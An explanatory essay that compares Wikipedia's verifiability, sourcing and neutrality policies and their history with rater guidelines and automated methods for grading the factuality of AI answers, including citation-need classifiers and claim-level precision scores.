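# Wikipedia's verifiability and source rules as a model for grading the factuality of AI

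## What does Wikipedia ask of a claim, and what does a factuality grader ask?

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Three core content policies together determine what articles in its English edition may state: verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. In factuality grading, a newer activity, a person or program checks the statements in an AI system's answer and scores the answer for accuracy. Editors and graders both work on claims, which are single statements that someone can check on their own, and both need a rule for what counts as support.

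### The three core content policies

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check material in a reliable source, meaning an independent published source with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Peer-reviewed journals, university textbooks and reputable newspapers usually qualify, but most personal blogs and forum posts do not. Editors keep a public list rating the outlets they argue about most. Even an editor who is certain of a fact may not add it until a reliable source has published it, a principle that Wikipedians have disputed for years.

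The rule does not require a footnote for every sentence. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example "the capital of France is Paris". Nobody is likely to object to it and sources for it obviously exist, so it is verifiable even if no one has verified it. Quotations need an inline citation, a reference attached to the statement itself, and so does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Whoever adds or restores the material must supply the reference. Other editors may delete an unsourced statement, or mark it "citation needed" while they wait.

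On Wikipedia, "original research" means any fact, allegation or idea that no reliable source has published, and any conclusion that an editor reaches by combining sources. In the policy's example, one source gives the United Nations' aim of keeping international peace, and another counts 160 wars since its founding. If an editor links the two facts with "but", the sentence implies that the UN has failed, which neither source stated. If the editor instead uses "and" and puts "only" before the number, the same facts imply success. Routine arithmetic is exempt, so an editor may work out a person's age from a date of birth.

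When sources disagree, Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to present the views found in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wrote in a January 2002 draft of the policy that articles should "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The requirement of proportion was added later. Because of it, the article on the Earth leaves out the modern belief that the Earth is flat, although an article about that belief can describe it at length.

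### Rater guidelines and who applies them

A rater guideline is a set of written instructions that human or automated graders follow when scoring AI answers. It specifies what to look at, which labels to use and how to handle awkward cases. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes a detailed example. Raters first read a model's output with the source document hidden and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the output. An output failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail. The researchers hid the source at first because they had found that raters were otherwise too lenient with unclear text.

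Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, none with a background in linguistics, used an early version of that guideline to rate a pilot batch of 50 to 100 items, and wrote a justification for every rating. The researchers rewrote the instructions where common errors clustered, and later added hard cases the annotators had collected.

Much of this work is contract labour. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies written by language models, which cost about $4 per biography. Google uses raters from the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. A Guardian report, reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), put their starting wages at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". One rater told the newspaper that colleagues with expert training earned less than they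 were worth.

Increasingly, the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, includes the full instructions for one. A model called o3 lists the factual claims in an answer. It then receives them in groups of ten, searches the web up to three times per claim, and marks each as true, false or unsure. These prompts serve the same purpose as guidelines for human raters. OpenAI also ran a grader with web access on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, and had people check its claims independently. They agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI manually inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more of the errors correctly than the people had, which is a reason not to assume that the human label is correct.

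The scores have two uses, and the first is comparing models in evaluations. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Because the test uses only conversations that had already produced an error, its error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

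In training, the score becomes a reward, and the model learns to write responses that raise it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and used the score as a reward signal. A factuality score can be used the same way, and the guideline then affects what the model learns to write as well as how people rank the model.

### Four questions about one sentence

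Calling a claim "supported" or "factual" can confuse four questions: whether the claim is true, whether any reliable source supports it, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the cited source is reliable.

An AI answer might contain the sentence "A misplaced decimal point gave spinach its reputation for iron" and cite *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016), a history of the legend published in a peer-reviewed journal.

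The sentence is very probably false. In the version that made the story famous, chemists of the 1890s misplaced the decimal point and overstated spinach's iron content tenfold. But Mielewczik and Moll found an 1852 encyclopaedia entry that already listed spinach as rich in iron, and an 1846 table of its iron-oxide content. One popular variant blames the Swiss scientist Gustav von Bunge, who was born in 1844. The criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the decimal error, could not find one, and attributed the inflated figures to bad measurement.

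Reliable sources still support the sentence. In 1995 an article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* stated that "a malpositioned decimal point gave a 10-fold overestimate of iron content". Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* reproduces the passage from Ole Bjørn Rekdal's paper on academic urban legends. Under Wikipedia's policy, peer-reviewed journals are usually the most reliable sources on medicine, so an editor in the encyclopedia's early years could have added the sentence and cited the article. An editor today would also have to consider Rekdal's paper, which, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) summarised it, found the decimal story as full of unsubstantiated statements as the tale it was supposed to correct. Wikipedia's verifiability policy now cites Rekdal's paper where it instructs editors to confirm that sources support the content.

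The article cited in the AI answer, however, does not support the claim. Mielewczik and Moll recount the decimal story as a legend and trace how it spread, without endorsing it. A hurried grader could miss this because the article contains so many of the relevant terms. The article is itself a sound source, a refereed study based on a search of dozens of newspaper, library and journal collections. The AI's sentence is false, though another reliable source supports it.

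If the sentence instead cited the 1981 piece in the *British Medical Journal* from which the 1995 article took the story, the citation would support it, but the sentence would still be false. The source's reliability would also be harder to judge. Wikipedia's verifiability policy distinguishes four things that editors mean by "source" (the work, its creator, the publication and the publisher), any of which can affect reliability. Here the publication is excellent, but the work is weak. It was a humorous opening to an editorial in the Christmas issue and gave no references for the spinach story. Its author, the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin, could not remember 29 years later where he had got the story.

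Spinach is not an isolated case. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the globe lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found 76 academic articles that repeated it. A grader who checked only whether a reliable source supports the estimate would have found dozens that do.

Publications also cite sound sources inaccurately. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* examined how later publications cited one paper on folic acid and birth defects, and found 70% of the citations inaccurate. Some reported the opposite of what the paper had found. That paper was an outlier, but the rate for 19 others from the same laboratory was still 12.3%, or about one citation in eight.

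### Which question a grader is asking

Published grading methods differ in which of these questions they cover. Rashkin and colleagues chose to measure attribution, which is whether a stated source supports a claim, and treated it as separate from whether the claim is true. Their test is whether an ordinary reader, given a passage P and a statement s, would agree that "According to P, s." For example, if the passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, a reader can accept that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. Wikipedia allows its editors to make the same kind of simple calculation. Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement that accurately repeats an unreliable page passes their test.

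Whether a claim can be checked may depend on context. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone replaces "he" with a name and specifies the occasion. OpenAI's instructions to its LLM judge similarly require each claim to be a self-contained sentence with its pronouns replaced. Their example splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims.

Min and colleagues ask whether one chosen body of text supports each claim. They call their measure factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker finds supported:

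factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

An answer with six claims, four of them supported, scores 66.7%. A model's overall score is the average across its answers, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. Splitting answers into claims matters because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims, and a single pass or fail for the whole sentence would hide the difference. In the ChatGPT biographies of 2023, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

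*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates the definition's three assumptions. First, there must be no debate about whether the source supports a claim. Second, all claims count equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Third, the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose to test biographies against Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well. They also warned that precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

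Scoring by rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, can instead favor longer answers. On HealthBench, a rubric-based test of health answers, a longer response has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

Under OpenAI's fact-checking prompt, the judge decides whether a claim is true, using the web as evidence. The prompt does not define a good source, so the judge has to decide alone whether to believe a page it finds. The judge labels a claim "unsure" when the evidence does not settle whether it is true.

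### Why graders want a procedure

Few people can judge most claims from what they already know. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could once skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. Google withdrew that option in December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a niche cardiology question. Such a contractor can guess, go by how confident the answer sounds, or look for something to compare it with.

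Similarly, a volunteer editor on Wikipedia usually cannot tell whether a stranger's addition about heart disease is right, and cannot know whether the stranger is a cardiologist. Under Wikipedia's policies, editors instead check whether the source contains the statement, which more people are able to do. The no original research policy explicitly limits the expertise needed to check claims based on primary sources, such as original documents and first-hand accounts. Editors may use these sources only for plain facts that a reader can confirm "without further, specialized knowledge".

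Comparing a claim with its source still takes some knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a rater has to already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

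## Why does Wikipedia test for verifiability and not truth?

Wikipedia's rule about sources grew out of an older rule about bias. The founders first asked contributors to describe disputes without taking sides. Within three years, contributors had found this hard to do among strangers unless everyone could see where a statement came from.

### From Nupedia to the verifiability policy

Experts wrote and vetted the articles of Nupedia, the free online encyclopedia that preceded Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales founded it, and Sanger, who had trained as a philosopher, was its editor in chief. In November 2000 Sanger completed editorial guidelines with a section called "Lack of Bias", which Nathaniel Tkacz (2012) quotes at length in *The Truth of Wikipedia*. Authors had to mention any opposing view that a significant minority of experts took seriously, and every party to a controversy had to be able to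 judge that the article treated its views fairly. An author could report that most experts held a view, but could not imply that the view was right.

Sanger also stopped Nupedia's experts from writing about their own research. He explained why to computer scientist Simson Garfinkel for *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (MIT Technology Review, 2008). Publishing findings that the relevant experts had not vetted would make Nupedia a front-line source of new information, and it had no way to do that job properly.

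Wikipedia opened on 15 January 2001 and let anyone edit. The next month, Wales and Sanger's short page *NeutralPointOfView* advised contributors to write about "what people believe" rather than "what is so". Wales believed that laissez-faire capitalism was the best social system, and he gave this as an example of a view an article should not argue for. The article should present the arguments of both advocates and opponents. Wales reasoned that what people believe is itself a matter of objective fact. He later described neutrality as a social device. Someone who thinks truth is socially constructed and someone who thinks it is correspondence to reality could work on the same article without agreeing on what truth is.

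An editor who follows this advice and writes that some economists hold a view may still have to show that they do. Few early contributors provided such evidence. *The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia*, an essay by an editor active since about 2003, recalls that people treated the site as scratch space for Nupedia, which would do the fact-checking later. Then people began using the site to promote their own physics theories. The editor believes, without having searched the archives, that editors working on physics and the other natural sciences were the first to tie inclusion to publication. A theory qualified for coverage if textbooks, survey articles or similar works discussed it. This let physicists keep a theory out without persuading its inventor that it was wrong.

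Garfinkel dates Wikipedia's neutrality policy to December 2001, its verifiability policy to August 2003 and its "no original research" policy to December 2003. Sanger had enforced the ban on original research at Nupedia before it was a written policy at Wikipedia. He left Wikipedia before the verifiability policy existed, and has more recently objected to how it rates sources. He told Garfinkel that contributors had added footnotes mainly to satisfy one another rather than to help the reader.

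### The first dispute over the rule

In August 2003 editors were already arguing about what the new rule meant, and much of the argument was about one sentence in the article on a writer named Daniel C. Boyer. The sentence stated that a book had received a favorable review in *Spam*, a small magazine in Boyer's home town. An editor called Martin looked for the review for about half an hour, found nothing, and removed the sentence without claiming it was false.

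Tim Starling, another editor, objected to this in a 2003 discussion preserved in Wikipedia's *Verifiability/Archive 1*, arguing that editors should remove statements they find implausible. He said local papers often praise local authors, so nobody had a reason to doubt this claim, and anyone who cared could contact the publisher. He also argued that finding evidence took time because most human knowledge was not freely available online, and that Wikipedia would be permanently smaller if editors deleted whatever lacked a reference. Printed sources contained errors too, so he doubted that the gain in accuracy would justify the loss.

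An editor called Oliver P. replied that a true statement nobody can verify looks exactly like a false one. Plausibility doesn't distinguish them, since anyone can invent plausible statements. A newcomer, SpeakerFTD, imagined someone building a website about a made-up ancient tribe, the "Wikiorians", and then writing an article that cites it. No source would contradict the article, because the tribe never existed. SpeakerFTD argued that asking for a source is therefore not enough, and that the source must be independent of the person who cites it.

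The strongest case for the rule is that anonymous contributors can check the same source even when they can't confirm each other's expertise. If two of them disagree about a historical event, they can open the same book and will usually agree about what is on the page. They may still disagree about whether the book is any good, but that is a narrower question, and editors can reuse the answer the next time someone cites the same author or publisher.

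Oliver P. also proposed that an editor who doubts a statement first check the article's references, then any other obvious resource. If neither supports the statement, the editor moves it to the article's discussion page, or talk page, with a list of what they tried. The statement goes back into the article when someone finds a reference. Martin copied this procedure into the new policy page. Another editor, Kat, argued that writers should supply references from the start, because checking facts is tedious and it is unfair to leave it to later editors.

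Boyer eventually mailed Martin a photocopy of the review. Martin thanked him, but readers of the article still had no practical way to see the review. SpeakerFTD had argued a week earlier that other people must be able to check a source with reasonable effort, and that this was almost impossible with a magazine that had a tiny local circulation.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

The rule gained force when outsiders began to take Wikipedia seriously. According to the essay on notability, newspaper columnists asked in 2004 and 2005 why anyone should trust an encyclopedia written by unvetted amateurs. Editors dismissed some of the criticism but accepted that they should document their sources, and by about 2006 they had a strong habit of citing them. By October 2008 the policy stated, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth."

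In November 2010, editors began an argument over the words "not truth" that lasted for years. They held two requests for comment, which are formal, archived discussions that someone closes by weighing the arguments. The first was in April 2011 and the second in June, and both split evenly. A working group then drafted a compromise and put it to the wider community in October 2011. The draft moved the phrase "verifiability, not truth" out of the opening and explained it further down. It also added a statement that verifiability is required for inclusion but doesn't guarantee it, and a passage on what to do when a sourced statement appears to be untrue.

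In Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011), supporters of the draft commented mainly on how the policy was misread, and most did not want to change how Wikipedia worked. One observed that newcomers whose edits had been criticized often read only the first sentence of the policy, concluded that Wikipedia did not care about truth, and left. Others complained of "wikilawyering", using the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. An editor who tried to show that a source contained a factual error could be told that truth was irrelevant, which blocked the discussion editors need to have when deciding whether a source is reliable.

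A few supporters objected to the principle as well as the slogan. An editor named Carrite called it the "most idiotic thing about Wikipedia" and wanted the threshold to be both verifiability and veracity. King of Hearts took a middle position, arguing that editors should first confirm that a reliable source backs a statement and only then consider whether it is true.

Editors who wanted to keep the phrase argued that its bluntness was useful. Wikipedia attracts people who are certain they know the truth about a conspiracy or a miracle cure, and "not truth" made it clear at once that certainty would not get their material in. Some opponents of the compromise thought that moving the phrase out of the opening would weaken this message. One supporter of the compromise wanted the extra explanation but said he would oppose any version that softened the phrase itself. Another supporter compared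 the phrase to a koan, a Zen riddle that expresses something deeper than its literal meaning, but thought a koan didn't belong in a policy's first sentence.

The debate continued after the October discussion. One version of the policy kept the slogan but explained it more carefully. It stated that verifiability "does not guarantee inclusion", and that the test was whether readers could check that a reliable source had already published the material, "not whether editors think unsourced material is true". The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quoted this version while defending the rule against the podcaster John Siracusa.

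Wikipedia editors removed the slogan from the policy's opening after a further discussion in 2012. Under a later wording, even information that editors were sure was true "must be verifiable" before they could add it. The policy's April 2024 text is more concrete, requiring the information to "have been previously published in a reliable source". A footnote records that the page used to express this principle as "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The text also keeps the compromise's other main point, that editors need not include everything verifiable and may agree to leave out information that does not improve an article.

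Under these two provisions, an editor's belief that a statement is true can never get it into an article without a source, but a well-founded belief that a sourced statement is false can help keep it out. For example, an editor who knows the history of the spinach legend can propose dropping the decimal-point story, even though a peer-reviewed article repeats it. The Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, and truth* goes further and argues that content must also conform to known, objective facts. The essay is the opinion of some contributors, not a policy, and it leaves open who decides what the known facts are when editors disagree.

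### Two people who knew better

In MIT Technology Review, Garfinkel criticized the principle itself. He argued that Wikipedia had replaced truth with "received truth", meaning whatever other publications had already printed. This mattered, he said, because so many people, including journalists and students, used the site as their first reference. He doubted that the publications deserved such deference, since many do no fact-checking, and many of those that do just call the article's subject and ask whether the details are right. He noted that the business-information company Dun and Bradstreet got some of its data on small firms from questionnaires the firms filled in themselves.

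Garfinkel's main example was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, composer and artist whose Wikipedia entry called him a film director. Lanier had made one short experimental film in the 1990s, which he considered awful. Whenever someone corrected the entry, another editor restored the description within a day. In May 2006 Lanier complained about this in an essay on the website Edge, and the essay persuaded Wikipedia's editors to accept the correction. The information still came from Lanier, and Garfinkel could only presume that Edge had checked it.

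The story shows a real oddity in the rule, but publication did help establish who was making the correction. Wikipedia could not tell whether the person editing the entry was Lanier or a vandal, whereas an essay under his name on Edge was much less likely to come from an impostor. Garfinkel conceded that the rule made "good technical and legal sense" for this reason. The 2024 policy also makes such corrections easier, because it lets people serve as sources on themselves, even on a personal website or social media account, if the claim is not unduly self-serving, does not involve other people, and leaves no reasonable doubt about who wrote it. The editors who kept calling Lanier a director would also have needed a source, since they were restoring disputed material.

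The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse had studied the records of the trial that followed the Haymarket affair, the 1886 bombing at a labor rally in Chicago. Wikipedia's article said that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. In a 2012 essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Messer-Kruse described trying to correct this by citing trial documents. Editors reversed his changes and told him that Wikipedia relied on secondary sources, in this case what historians had written about the trial. He waited until his own book on the trial came out and cited that, but the editors rejected it as a minority view that could not displace what most historians had written. One of them explained that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would report that most said green and one said blue.

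Both sides had a reasonable point. Reading a trial record and drawing a conclusion against the published histories is original research, and Wikipedia's editors had no way to judge whether Messer-Kruse had done it well. Other historians could judge it, and his book let them start. Once the book was out, his claim was verifiable under the policy, and the remaining dispute was over how much weight to give it. By the editors' own reasoning, the article should have given his view a sentence, without replacing the majority account. But the rules gave editors no way to take into account that the lone historian had looked at the evidence more closely than the others. An encyclopedia that weighs views by how many published sources hold them will be slow to reflect a correction when the older accounts have been copied from one book to the next.

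Other subjects have too little published about them for sources to disagree. The essay on notability, which supports the sourcing rule, describes its author's attempt to write about industrial and noise musicians. Some were plainly prominent to anyone who followed the genre, but hardly any scholar or journalist had written about them, and the author had found only one book on noise music. Wikipedia could break its rule or leave the musicians out, and either choice would bring complaints. The author blames the fields that failed to study the subject, which may be right but does not help a reader who wants to know about the musicians. The same problem arises with a result that an AI system has found and nobody has yet published.

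### Did Wikipedia really set truth aside?

Tkacz thought that Wikipedia's admirers and critics were both wrong to believe it had abandoned truth. Admirers such as the scholar Joseph Reagle credited the site's success to its "abandonment of 'truth'", which let people with different beliefs work together. Garfinkel, a critic, regretted the abandonment.

Tkacz gives the example "Jesus was resurrected". Wikipedia cannot state this as fact because people seriously contest it. An editor can rewrite it as "Most Christians believe in the resurrection of Jesus", and the article no longer takes a position on the resurrection. But the new sentence is also a claim about the world and can be false. Editors still need a way to establish that most Christians believe this, and that the claim is uncontested enough to state without a qualifier. In Tkacz's terms, the rewriting redirects the question of truth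 to a different statement. Similar questions follow, such as whether a source is reliable and how prominent a view is, and the policies contain detailed procedures for answering them.

Tkacz concluded that people can collaborate on Wikipedia because they share these procedures, not because they have stopped caring what is true. He saw both the Messer-Kruse affair and a similar one in 2005 involving a climate scientist as clashes between two "truth regimes", each with its own experts. In the Messer-Kruse affair, the editors were experts in Wikipedia's rules, while the historian was an expert on the trial.

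The first half of this argument is convincing. Even an editor who only compares a sentence with its citation is checking whether it is true that the source states this. Wales had made nearly the same point in 2001 when he called people's beliefs a matter of objective fact. The second half is weaker as an answer to Messer-Kruse. He complained that the article made a false statement about what happened in a courtroom, and whether the prosecution presented such evidence does not depend on how an encyclopedia decides what to print. Tkacz explains why the editors and Messer-Kruse talked past each other, but a reader who wants to know about the trial still needs to know which of them was right.

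### What the rule offers a reader

If editors have followed the policy, a reader can assume that the information in an article was published by a reliable source and does not rest on an editor's memory or opinion. The reader can read that source and disagree with it. The policy does not guarantee that the source is correct, or that anyone besides the editor who added it has checked it against the article. Editors use a "failed verification" tag to mark citations that turn out not to support the text.

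A claim can be verifiable even if it is hard to check. The 2024 policy tells editors not to reject a reliable source because it is expensive or hard to reach, and accepts that some rare historical sources may exist only in museum collections or archives. It defines "published" as made available to the public in some form, which includes the inscription on a tombstone, even though a reader may have to visit the cemetery to check it.

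## Which claims need a citation?

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires inline citations for quotations, material that editors have challenged or are likely to challenge, and contentious matter about people who are alive or recently died. The "likely" requirement is the hardest to apply because an editor has to predict what other people will doubt.

### Challenges and the burden of proof

An editor challenges a claim by raising a concern that it is unverifiable, original research or factually wrong. Complaints about neutrality, style or level of detail do not count as challenges, according to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges. Under Wikipedia's essay on material likely to be challenged, a statement qualifies if there is a better than even chance that someone will, in good faith, remove it, tag it or question it on the talk page. Editors estimate that chance from their own experience,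 so two careful editors can disagree about the same sentence.

Some editors ask for unnecessary citations. One wanted a citation for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. The example comes from The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022), a reprint in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper of an essay that 91 editors wrote together from 2007 onward. According to the essay, editors sometimes ask for citations because they dislike a statement, not because anyone needs to verify it. The essay also notes that reviewers sometimes object to an uncited paragraph ending when they assess Good Articles, which are articles that have passed an editor's review against six published criteria. Those criteria require inline citations only for certain material, such as quotations, statistics, published opinion and contentious statements about living people.

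Wikipedia's page on why most sentences should be cited makes the opposite case, which is also reasonable. If only the last sentence of a paragraph has a reference, an editor who wants to know whether it covers the earlier sentences may have to search the article's history to see who added what. The page's author twice proposed requiring a reference for every sentence that isn't obvious, and the community rejected the proposal both times.

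An editor who adds or restores a claim has the initial burden of proof. Once they have supplied a source they believe in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who removes the claim has to name a specific problem, such as that the source is unreliable or does not support the text.

The policy encourages editors to look for a source before tagging or removing an unsourced claim they think is verifiable. But they should immediately delete contentious, unsourced material about living people. Wales wanted deletion to be the norm for a much wider range of claims. In May 2006 he complained on a mailing list that editors were tagging "random speculative" information they should have removed "aggressively" unless they could source it. The current policy is more cautious, and warns that some editors object when people frequently make large-scale deletions without otherwise improving the text.

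### When the tag began

The tag prints "citation needed" in small raised type after a statement. It was almost certainly first used before 2006, the year given in Zachary McDowell and Matthew Vetter's 2022 book *Wikipedia and the Representation of Reality* and in Know Your Meme's entry on the phrase (2010), which specifies February. For *Analyzing and Predicting Quality Flaws in User-generated Content*, Anderka (2013) processed the whole edit history of English Wikipedia up to January 2012 and found that the template dates from June 2005. Anderka's text gives 5 June, but the accompanying table lists the tag as 2,394 days old on 4 January 2012, which means it dates from 15 June. A saved version of the template by an editor called Ta bu shi da yu is also dated 15 June.

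In 2005, when "citation needed" and "dubious" were the only inline tags, editors placed 5,754 of them. In 2006 they placed 256,480 inline tags, which may be why people remember "citation needed" as starting that year. By January 2012 editors had used "citation needed" 2.07 million times, a third of all the cleanup tags that Anderka counted.

### A taxonomy of reasons to cite

In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why editors ask for citations and whether a program could learn to do the same. They started with "citation needed" tags, since an editor who adds one can type in a reason. They grouped the entries from more than 200,000 tags by similarity, but set this data aside because editors had often used the field to report a broken link or record the date instead of giving a reason.

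They then condensed the citation rules of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias into 28. They also took Featured Articles, the encyclopedia's highest grade, removed the citation marks, and asked 36 editors which of the highlighted sentences needed a citation and why. From the rules and the answers they drew up 13 reasons. Eight are reasons to cite:

- a direct quotation or close paraphrase
- statistics or data
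- a surprising or controversial claim
- a person's opinion
- a person's private life
- a technical or scientific claim
- a historical or general fact that is not common knowledge
- any other reason

The remaining five are reasons to leave a citation out. The sentence may be common knowledge, summarize something the article cites further down, describe the plot of the book or film the article is about, or repeat a claim that is cited elsewhere. The fifth reason is again "other". The second and fourth reasons concern only where the reference goes, so a grader who borrows the list should still check those claims.

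To test the taxonomy, the researchers asked 35 English Wikipedia editors to label sentences by choosing from these reasons. The editors judged that 255 sentences needed a citation and 80 did not. About 80% of the 255 were historical facts, quotations or scientific facts. The researchers then had three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each of 166 of the sentences. The workers knew that each sentence had a citation in the original article and only had to choose the reason. They agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choices among eight options.

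The workers also mostly agreed with the editors about quotations, statistics, science and history, but less often about opinions. Many of the disagreements came from sentences that made more than one claim. One sentence said that the actor Hugh Jackman supports a football club, that his mother took him to its ground as a child, and that he declined to invest in it. The workers classed this as private life and the editors as history. Splitting the sentence into separate claims, as factuality graders do, would probably have removed some of the disagreement. Redi and colleagues did not ask the workers whether a sentence needed a citation, because they thought answering this required experience of editing Wikipedia.

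### Training a program to spot missing citations

To predict whether a sentence needs a citation, researchers trained a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sentence word by word, and also gave it the title of the section. They used 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia's Featured Articles, half with inline citations and half from paragraphs with no citations. The network trained on half of the sentences and was tested on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that had citations with the share of cited sentences it flagged, was 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Individual editors who judged Featured Article sentences out of context scored 0.766. They recognized nearly all the sentences that had citations, but also asked for citations where the articles had none.

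The comparison makes the program look better than it was. The correct answer was whatever the article's editors had done, so a person who reasonably wanted one more citation was marked wrong. The program had also learned Wikipedia's footnoting habits as well as which claims need support. In Featured Articles, the best single clue to whether a sentence had a citation was whether it was in the introduction, where Wikipedians usually leave citations out (a correlation of −0.62). The strongest clue from the wording, verbs such as "say", had a correlation of only 0.11.

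The model did not work on other kinds of text. When tested on sentences from British and American political debates that fact-checkers had marked as worth checking or not, it labeled most as needing no citation. Another version predicted the reason for a citation, using 4,000 sentences that the paid workers had labeled. Its average F1 was 0.28, with 0.61 for historical claims but only 0.04 for controversial ones, which a grader would most want to find.

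Redi also worked on a newer system that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, now runs. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, trained it on 100,000 featured-article sentences in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They tested it on those languages plus Japanese, Portuguese, Chinese, Italian and Persian. The model is a small, fast version of Google's multilingual BERT, and its input is the sentence being assessed, the sentences before and after it, the section title and the language.

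The deployed version classifies 67.6% of test sentences correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. About a third of the sentences it flags have no citation in the featured article, and it misses about a quarter of the sentences that do have one. The most accurate model tested reached 70.7% but took more than four times as long per sentence. The 2019 program scored 59% on the English part of the new test. One likely reason is that the newer test counts every uncited sentence as not needing a citation, even in paragraphs with references, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

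The researchers also asked four Llama and Mistral language models the question, without giving them any training examples. The models were right between 52% and 57% of the time. They are far weaker than current models, so we can't infer much from the result about how well a good LLM judge would do today.

The system combines its predictions into a score for each article:

reference need = uncited sentences that need a citation ÷ (cited sentences + uncited sentences that need a citation)

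An article with 30 cited sentences and 10 uncited ones that the model flags scores 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, and a lower score is better. The system counts every cited sentence as one that needed a citation, and does not check whether the source supports it. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, offers the scores to the system's first users, which are outside organizations that reuse Wikipedia's text. Baigutanova and colleagues had not yet evaluated the system with Wikipedia's editors, and they warn that it may not work well outside Wikipedia.

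### Choosing which claims to check

A person grading a long AI answer rarely has time to check every claim, and could use the taxonomy to decide where to start. They could check quotations, statistics, scientific findings and statements about named people first, and leave well-known facts, such as the capital of France, for later. An automated grader that can check every claim still needs a rule for which ones count, because easy claims raise the score. Even the best Wikipedia articles leave many sentences without a citation. In the featured articles that Baigutanova and colleagues examined, the typical share of sentences with a citation was between 40% and 57% in nine of the ten languages. In German it was 23%, partly because German editors often list their sources at the end of the article.

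The policy also requires more evidence for exceptional claims, which need several high-quality sources. Warning signs include important news that mainstream sources have not covered, a remark that seems out of character for the person quoted, and a finding that contradicts the prevailing view in its field. A rater guideline could easily adopt this rule. OpenAI's fact-checking prompt for GPT-5 instead allowed up to three searches for each claim, however surprising it was.

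The rule is weak because it relies on predicting which claims people will doubt, and people do not always doubt the claims that are wrong. The story of spinach and the decimal point spread because it sounded right, and a grader who checked only the claims that readers were likely to challenge could easily have missed it. Earlier research cited by Redi and colleagues found that editors, too, add references mainly to protect text they think someone might remove. Chen and Roth, in *{{Citation needed}}*, found that editors tend to add references during periods of heavy editing, after an article has matured. A sentence in a young article may therefore lack a citation only because the article has not reached that stage.

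What counts as common knowledge depends on the reader. Most people in Norwich know which team plays at Carrow Road, but that isn't common knowledge in most other places. Wikipedia can partly rely on its readers to sort this out, since anyone who doubts a sentence can tag it as needing a citation. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may have asked because they knew nothing about the subject. A cardiologist and a patient would challenge different sentences in the same answer about heart disease, and the patient might challenge none. A rater guideline that borrows Wikipedia's test should therefore specify whose doubts count. A skeptical reader who knows the field is probably a better choice than the person who asked.

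### "Not yet supported" as a label

Editors use Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag to mark a claim that lacks a source, which does not imply that the claim is false. They use a separate "dubious" tag for statements whose accuracy is disputed. Wikipedia's information page on "citation needed" tells editors to consider whether a statement is probably factual before they tag it, and to correct or delete it if not.

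Many factuality scores don't distinguish contradicted claims from those that merely lack support. Suppose that two AI answers make ten claims each, and a grader finds support for six in both. In the first answer, evidence contradicts the other four. In the second, the grader finds no evidence either way. Factual precision is 60% for both, although the first answer is clearly worse. Reporting supported, contradicted and not-yet-supported claims separately would show the difference. The grading guideline can also adopt Wikipedia's exception for living people, so that a claim accusing a real person of a crime fails outright if the grader can find no source.

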